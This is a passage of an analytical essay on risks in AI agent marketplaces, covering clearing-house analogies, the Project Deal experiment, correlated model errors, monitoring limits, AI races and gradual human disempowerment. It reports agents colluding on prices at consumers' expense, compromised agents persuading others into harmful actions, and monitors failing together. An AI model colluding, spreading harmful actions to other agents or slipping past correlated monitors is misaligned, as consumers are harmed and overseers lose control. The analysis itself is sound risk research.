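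Regulators now test whether these institutions could survive a crisis. The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Stress Test* found that all three British clearing houses had enough money set aside for a severe market shock in which the two costliest members defaulted. PostTrade 360's *BoE stress test UK CCPs fit but concentration costs raise questions* reports that when the Bank added the cost of selling the defaulters' large, hard-to-sell positions, use of the default fund rose from 19% to 39% at ICE Clear Europe and from 12% to 53% at LME Clear. A test of an agent marketplace could be misleading in the same way if it assumed that the operator could easily sell a failed owner's assets or find someone to finish its jobs.

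Clearing houses also depend on the same few firms. At the end of 2025, the five largest members of a typical clearing house supplied 52% of its initial margin, according to *IM concentration at CCPs hits multi-year high in Q4*. *Twin member default would hit up to 23 CCPs* describes an FSB study of 26 clearing houses, which found that if the two largest members of one house defaulted, there could also be defaults at up to 23 others. Testing each house alone would therefore understate the danger.

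Clearing can also turn one kind of risk into another. When prices swing, clearing houses protect themselves by asking members for more margin, and they may all do so on the same day. In a speech reported in Asianet Newsable's *SEBI Chief Urges Greater Margin Model Transparency for Market Safety* (2026), Tuhin Kanta Pandey, who chairs India's market regulator, warned that these simultaneous calls can leave members short of cash. He also warned about clearing houses that rely on the same technology suppliers. An agent marketplace that raised every owner's stake during a panic could similarly force honest owners to withdraw just when others needed them to trade.

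On the whole, the evidence favours clearing, at least for large, active markets with careful operators. It doesn't support judging a clearing house by how smoothly it runs in quiet years.

### Rehearsing a failure

In November 2025, 38 clearing houses jointly simulated the collapse of a firm that belonged to many of them, as the Bank of England's *2025 CCP Global International Default Simulation* describes. They practised limiting the losses on its trades, auctioning its positions and communicating with members. Most also practised "porting", which means moving a failed member's clients to a surviving member so that the clients keep their assets and can go on trading. Running the exercise jointly was a harder test than running it separately, because the same staff and firms had to respond to several clearing houses at once.

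Operators of agent marketplaces could rehearse the collapse of a large owner they have in common. They would need a separate exercise for the failure of an operator, which the clearing houses' drill doesn't cover. In that exercise, another venue would have to take over the registry, return the stakes, read the old logs and recognise the reputations that agents had earned. Timing this in a test market would help the evaluator estimate the loss from a failure (1,000 in the example), but not how likely a failure is. If nobody can move the records, owners depend on the operator more than its terms of service suggest.

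### Who pays when participants get on better

Rules that make trade smoother for participants can harm people who had no say in them. Reid and colleagues point out that collusion differs from most failures of multi-agent systems because the firms that deploy the agents usually benefit, while consumers lose. They cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% after stations with one or two local rivals adopted pricing software. If a station had been earning 8 cents a litre, drivers would have paid almost 3 cents more. An evaluator who surveyed only the stations would have found satisfied users, higher profits and no disputes.

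No marketplace rule caused that increase, but rules can have the same effect. Danish concrete prices rose after the competition authority began publishing them, and a contract that stops two agents from betraying each other can also hold a cartel together. Before approving a rule that reduces conflict among sellers, an evaluator should therefore record what customers pay and how much they buy. A price rise alone may reflect better quality or higher costs, but if quality and costs stay the same and customers buy less, the reduced conflict has probably harmed customers.

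Losses can also fall on taxpayers. When the Hong Kong clearing house failed in 1987, it stayed closed for four days until the government rescued it with HK$1 billion. A risk estimate based only on traders' losses would have left out the taxpayers. An operator that has become too important to close may have the same hidden government backing, which would give its users less reason to ask how safe it is.

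### People with weaker agents

Harm can also move to participants inside the venue whose agents represent them poorly. Anthropic's Project Deal, an office market in which agents traded 69 employees' belongings, shows that this disadvantage can be hard to see. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people, goods and instructions. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees exchanged goods according to one of the all-Opus runs, but didn't learn which run was real until after a survey.

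In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Anthropic also compared 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic's estimates of Opus's average price advantage across all four runs cover only completed deals, so they may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

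The people with Haiku mostly didn't seem to notice. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest preference, but participants also rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Baronchelli observes that people could see only the deal they got, not the one they might have got.

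Users also couldn't easily make up for a weaker model by giving it better instructions. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold. It also had no statistically significant effect on the sale price once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either.

This was a pilot among volunteers from one company who each had $100 to spend, and stronger models have since replaced the ones it used, so the gap between a good agent and a poor one in a commercial market could be larger or smaller. Anthropic also varied the agents and kept the rules the same, so the experiment doesn't show that a rule moved harm to anyone. A marketplace operator could look for this effect with a similar comparison, by repeating a sample of real negotiations in simulation, giving one side a different agent, and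 comparing the prices for the same item. Doing this under both the old rules and the new ones would show whether the new rules widened the gap. For example, a switch from posted prices to private bargaining might increase the number of sales while making each purchase more expensive for people with weak agents.

### When moving risk is worth it

Some rules move risk on purpose, which can be sensible even when the average loss doesn't fall. Suppose each of 100 owners has a 1% chance each year of losing 10,000, which would ruin any of them. If each pays 100 a year into a shared fund, the average cost is the same, but a loss no longer ruins anybody in an ordinary year. A clearing house does something similar, and a regulator can inspect it more easily than thousands of private contracts.

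Insurance could improve the arrangement in the illustrative example too. Suppose the operator pays 25 a year for a policy that fully covers the cost of its failure. The total gets slightly worse, rising from 72 to 77, because the insurer has expenses and wants a profit, but the victims of a failure would get their money back. To set its price, the insurer also has to estimate the chance of failure, which was the hardest number to estimate. It loses money if its estimate is too low, so its price would be more informative than the operator's assurances. However, an insurer with no past cases to use may refuse to cover the risk.

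Whether it is justified to move a risk deliberately depends first on whether the people who now bear it know about it and have either agreed to it or get something in return. Nasdaq's members had paid into a default fund and could have known what it was for. German drivers had no such arrangement with petrol stations, and people with Haiku didn't know they were at a disadvantage.

Enough money must also be in place before the loss occurs. Nasdaq's fund was large enough, but Hong Kong needed a rescue. A fund that covers one failure at a time may be far too small if many agents fail together because they share a model.

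The party that controls the risk should bear a substantial share of the loss. Nasdaq Clearing set Aas's margin requirement but paid only 6% of the loss that the margin didn't cover. An operator with so little at stake can attract business by asking for low margin and leave its members to pay most of the cost of a mistake. Making it pay a larger share before its members pay would give it more reason to be careful, but a share it couldn't afford would only make it more likely to fail.

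Finally, someone independent must be able to see the risk where it ends up and act on it, for instance by demanding larger deposits or closing the operator in an orderly way. In the example, the 20 that moved to the operator could meet all these conditions, but the 40 that moved to other venues probably meets none, because the owners who took their trade there wanted to avoid such supervision.

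## Structural risks that interaction rules do not reach

Some harm occurs outside marketplaces, and some comes from markets in which every deal went well. A simple test is whether the harm would still happen if every marketplace had excellent rules and every agent followed them. Most fraud between agents would stop, but a fault in a model shared by thousands of agents could still do damage, and so could a race between AI developers or a slow loss of human influence over the economy.

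Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, describes catastrophes that no single person or AI system causes, and calls avoiding them "a problem of mechanism design". This is right in a broad sense, since taxes and treaties are also rules that change incentives. But an interaction protocol is only one kind of mechanism, and it binds only the agents that use it.

### Why more agents don't cancel a shared error

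Suppose *N* agents each estimate a price, and the errors in each estimate have variance σ², a measure of how widely they spread. If the errors are unrelated, the average of the estimates has variance σ²/*N*, so 100 agents cut it by 99%. Now suppose that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the total error then has *N* terms of σ², one for each agent, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each agent paired with each other agent. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

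σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*].

Only the second part shrinks as agents join. The table gives the result as a multiple of σ². Its last two columns use the correlations from Begin and colleagues' prediction market, which were 0.40 for agents on different models and 0.68 for agents on the same model.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.40 | ρ = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
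| 100 | 0.01 | 0.208 | 0.406 | 0.683 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred agents are worth about five independent ones, and so are a million. If the correlation comes from how developers trained the models, better contracts and reputations between the agents won't lower it. The operator may not notice a problem. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when agents share a model, a shared failure can look like genuine agreement, because every agent confidently reaches the same conclusion and none objects.

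Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive the same formula for software monitors whose errors are correlated. They say that a fifth monitor adds almost nothing if it reads the same log as the other four, but this is true only when the monitors' errors are nearly identical. At a correlation of 0.2, the fifth monitor still lowers the variance from 0.40 to 0.36.

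### Shocks and contagion

Nagaraj and Lee are more interested in rare disasters than in everyday errors. In their main example, a fault in a shared model occurs in 3% of periods and does 1 unit of harm to each agent. Each agent's own unrelated mistakes add 0.15 on average, so the expected harm per agent is 0.18. To measure the risk of disaster, they average the harm over the worst 5% of periods. When there are many agents, the unrelated mistakes average out to about 0.15 per agent in every period, and the shared fault occurs in three fifths of the worst periods. The average harm per agent in those periods is therefore 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75, and adding more agents does not reduce it. Without the shared fault, it would fall towards 0.15 as the number of agents grew.

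This is a common-shock floor. If the fault costs *M* and has probability *p*, the unrelated mistakes cost μ, and the worst periods make up a share *w* of the total, the floor is

*Mp*/*w* + μ,

as long as *p* is no larger than *w*. An operator can lower it by reducing *M*, for example by capping what each agent may spend. To lower *p*, somebody has to make the model more reliable, and that is the developer's job.

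Interaction rules have more influence over faults that spread from agent to agent. Suppose that each compromised agent passes the problem to β others on average. Outbreaks stay small if β is below 1. Above 1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a share *S* of all the agents, where

*S* = 1 − e^(−β*S*).

At β = 2, that share is 80%. If the operator splits the agents into four groups that can't reach one another, an outbreak that starts in one group reaches at most 20% of all agents. An attacker who starts an outbreak in every group can still reach 80%.

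The operator also has to count persuasion as a way harm spreads. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's cases, each compromised agent infects on average 0.8 others through shared tools, which looks safe, but also talks another 0.4 into the same harmful action. If the persuaded agents then spread the problem in both ways, β is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of agents. Nagaraj and Lee cite experiments by Hansen and Lee (2025) that suggest presentation alone can sway an agent. When the experimenters used red for good news and green for bad, language models got about a quarter of their trading decisions wrong. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting which agents may message one another and ensuring that a request from another agent never carries the owner's authority.

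### Harm that nobody can undo

The monograph's boldest claim is that monitoring cannot lower the risk of an irreversible catastrophe. If such events occur at a rate Λ, the chance of at least one within a time *T* is

1 − e^(−Λ*T*).

At a rate of 2% a year, the chance over ten years is 18%. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this chance stays the same regardless of how many monitors there are or how fast they react.

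The proof assumes that the harmful act is instantaneous and that nothing the monitors do changes how often it happens. The conclusion that only prevention works then follows almost immediately, because a monitor can't interrupt an instantaneous act. But if a payment takes an hour to become final, a monitor that reacts within a minute can stop it. Nagaraj and Lee accept this, but they classify a built-in delay as prevention, so their conclusion is partly a matter of definition.

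The result is more encouraging for protocol operators than it sounds, because settlement delays, confirmation steps and hard limits are all interaction rules. Nagaraj and Lee give a cap on trade size as one example of prevention, and an exchange can enforce that cap before it accepts an order. The result is a problem for operators who rely on logs and alarms, and for anyone who expects a marketplace to stop an agent from deleting a database somewhere else.

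Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers in the monograph to illustrate how the model behaves, and they describe estimating them for real markets as an unsolved problem. Their simulations closely match the formulas, which confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about real agents. The probability of a fault that hits every agent is especially hard to estimate, because an operator may have seen one such event or none.

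### Agents that follow one another under stress

Agents can also fail together without sharing a model. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that each make unrelated mistakes, which cause an average harm of 0.15, and add a fraction λ of the average harm the others cause. The average harm then settles at 0.15/(1 − λ). If agents mostly ignore one another in calm periods (λ = 0.1) but rely on one another under stress (λ = 0.6), the average harm is 0.167 in calm periods and 0.375 under stress. If 3% of periods are stressed, the average across all periods is 0.173, but the average across the worst 5% is 0.292.

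Using different models doesn't help here, because the agents all become more deferential at the same moment, which links their failures. Dividing the agents into 64 separate groups removes about nine tenths of the gap between 0.292 and 0.173, but only if the groups come under stress at different times, and a market-wide panic would hit them all at once.

Nobody has yet tested whether AI agents become more deferential under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call the premise a conjecture. Hansen and Lee found that language models followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals in the original version of the experiment. When told to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd in some cases where doing so was profitable. Deference therefore seems to depend partly on instructions, which an agent's owner can change.

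If the conjecture is right, this is a shared risk that interaction rules could reduce. An operator could collect every agent's decision before showing any agent what the others chose. But agents would then also miss useful warnings from one another.

### Races in which the players make the rules

A race between developers gives each a reason to be less careful. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe work advances a company by 1 and unsafe work by 1.5, and unsafe work earns more in each round whatever the rival does. At the end, however, the risk a company has built up may wipe out everything it earned. Over an average game of nine rounds, a company that always chooses safe work advances by 9 and one that always chooses unsafe work by 13.5. Real races may be worse, because a company in this game loses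 only its own earnings, whereas a real accident could harm people outside the race.

A marketplace operator could fine the unsafe choice, just as it fines defection in the prisoner's dilemma. But AI developers write many of the rules that agents follow and run some of the platforms, so they would have to fine themselves. A government can fine every developer in its country, but no higher authority can fine governments that race one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but says this is hard beyond a state's borders.

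*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Suppose the multiple is 1, and a state reaches a capability of 10 if it hurries and 8 if it is careful. If both hurry, each has a security of 0. If only one is careful, its security falls to −2. If both are careful, both stay at 0, and the risk of an accident is lower. Neither would lose relative security under a binding agreement to be careful, but there is no operator to bind them.

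Such an agreement therefore has to enforce itself. Repetition can keep agents cooperating, but a race may not repeat. If the winner gains an irreversible lead, there is no later round in which to punish it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, suggests that renewing them repeatedly could make agreement easier and that better verification technology would also help. False findings, or monitoring whose results the parties don't share, could make it harder. The model doesn't consider companies and governments together, although a government can promise only as much restraint as it can get from its own companies.

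*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If each government feared losing control of the AI more than a stalemate with its rival, it would be willing to stop as long as the other did. They would then mainly need proof that the other side had stopped, and no fine would be necessary. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) applies mechanism design to the race itself. A Pigouvian charge makes people pay for the harm they do to others, so someone must have the power to collect it from everyone in the race.

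Agent marketplaces have one indirect way to influence developers. A large marketplace could refuse agents from any developer that skipped agreed safety tests, and that developer would lose customers. But this would not affect models that a developer uses only internally, and a developer far enough ahead of its competitors might care more about its lead than about this year's sales.

### Losing influence through good deals

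*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes sudden failures, such as a blackout in an AI-run electricity grid, from slow erosion, such as growing political polarisation on social media. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow process that could leave people permanently unable to influence their own societies.

The argument starts from the need that economies and states have for people. In the United States, pay for work has long been about 60% of national output, and consumer spending is about 70%. Workers can strike, customers can boycott, and a government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does most of the work, people lose wages and bargaining power, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to them. Nobody has to plan this, and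 each AI system may be doing exactly what its owner asked, because firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't.

A well-run market for agents could push people out of decisions faster. Suppose a firm would save 10 a day by leaving its purchasing to agents, but expects to lose 12 to fraud and disputes, so it keeps its human buyers. Verified identities, reliable reputations and enforceable contracts then cut the expected losses to 3, and the firm replaces the buyers. The market operator's records accurately show more trade and less fraud. Tomašev and colleagues see a related danger in their own plan. If common standards make it almost free to replace human work with agents, "hyper-adoption" could outpace the building of safety measures. They are worried about a sudden jump in what the agents can do together, but the same low costs would also speed up the replacement of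 human decision-makers.

*How to Count AIs* addresses this objection to its own proposal, which would give agents a legal identity through companies that people own and AI systems run. It replies that AI will become an important part of the economy anyway, and that the remedies for some kinds of disempowerment are political. That defence is reasonable, but it implies that identity and liability rules do not remedy those kinds of disempowerment.

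Critch's version of the story is a "production web" of automated companies. Competition pushes firms to automate their management, and the automated firms increasingly trade with one another. Eventually they no longer need people, and they use up the farmland and drinking water that people depend on. Critch tells the story three times with the same ending, changing which jobs are automated first and whether the banks keep up. In the third version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and the stricter ones follow or fall behind, so a marketplace with perfect records would not change the outcome.

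If every AI system served its owner faithfully, it isn't obvious why companies would stop benefiting their owners, since a faithful AI manager should warn the board before the water runs out. The most likely reason is that each board gives up regular checks to keep pace with its rivals, even though all the boards would prefer a slower pace. This is a bargaining failure, which the boards could in principle fix with an agreement that bound them all.

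People might also resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes the danger worse and leaving out conflict and organised opposition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment, and that disempowerment becomes permanent only if people also lose every realistic way to regain influence. These are good reasons to doubt that the process is inevitable, but the resistance would come from voters, unions and governments, so they don't show that marketplace rules would stop it.

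### How much further a protocol could reach

An operator could still do something about each of these risks. For shared models, the most direct step is to require that agents run on a mixture of models. If half the agents in Begin and colleagues' market ran on one model and half on another, the floor in the table would fall from 0.68 to 0.54. Four equal groups would lower it to 0.47, but adding more groups could never bring it below 0.40. Lowering it further would require developers to build models that fail in less similar ways, which an operator can reward but can't do itself. The operator would also need reliable proof of which model each agent runs on, and enough good models to choose from. Owners who had to give up the best model might leave.

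An operator needs less outside help to slow agents down, at least when guarding against sudden failures, because it can apply such measures by itself to everything that passes through its channels. Besides circuit breakers, Tomašev and colleagues suggest very small taxes on each interaction, though they say these carry their own risks. They would also let the market quarantine agents that rapidly create new agents or take over too much computing power, which would give the operator still more control.

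The same measures could slow the automation of a whole economy only if they covered every competing marketplace, including those abroad. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value people give up by limiting AI, the stronger the incentive to get around the limits, and that countries that accept limits may end up with weaker economies than countries that don't. They therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, and say that success would depend on international coordination.

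A protocol can also reserve decisions for people by requiring a person's signature before a deal is completed. The signature protects human influence only if the person has the time and knowledge to judge the deal and is free to refuse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that people can keep formal authority after they have lost real influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, and the AI's values shape their output, important work could drift away from human values even with a person on every team. An operator can check how often people overrule their agents, but it can't make an employer give its staff time to consider each deal when a rival's staff approve everything immediately.

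The best argument for giving interaction rules a wider role is that many large risks build up from small transactions. The production web, for example, grows through individual contracts, and a marketplace operator sees each one. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue to support people and pay for human participation in important sectors, and a marketplace would be a convenient place to collect such a tax.

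It would be a poor place to set the tax rate. Nobody can calculate how much one automated purchase weakens human influence, and the buyer and seller, who both gain from the purchase, could avoid the tax by trading elsewhere. Deciding how much growth to give up for human influence is also a political choice, and the need for such choices is one reason Google DeepMind left structural risks out of its safety plan. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise concludes that much of the work on gradual loss of control has to happen in society, by managing how AI enters it and making sure people's needs are met.

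Sales taxes already divide the work this way. Shops collect the money, while a legislature sets the rate and inspectors make sure every shop charges it. Marketplaces for agents could also report how much money agents spend without human supervision, which is one of the measures Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking. A government could then decide whether the amount was too high and, if so, apply the same limit to every marketplace in the country.
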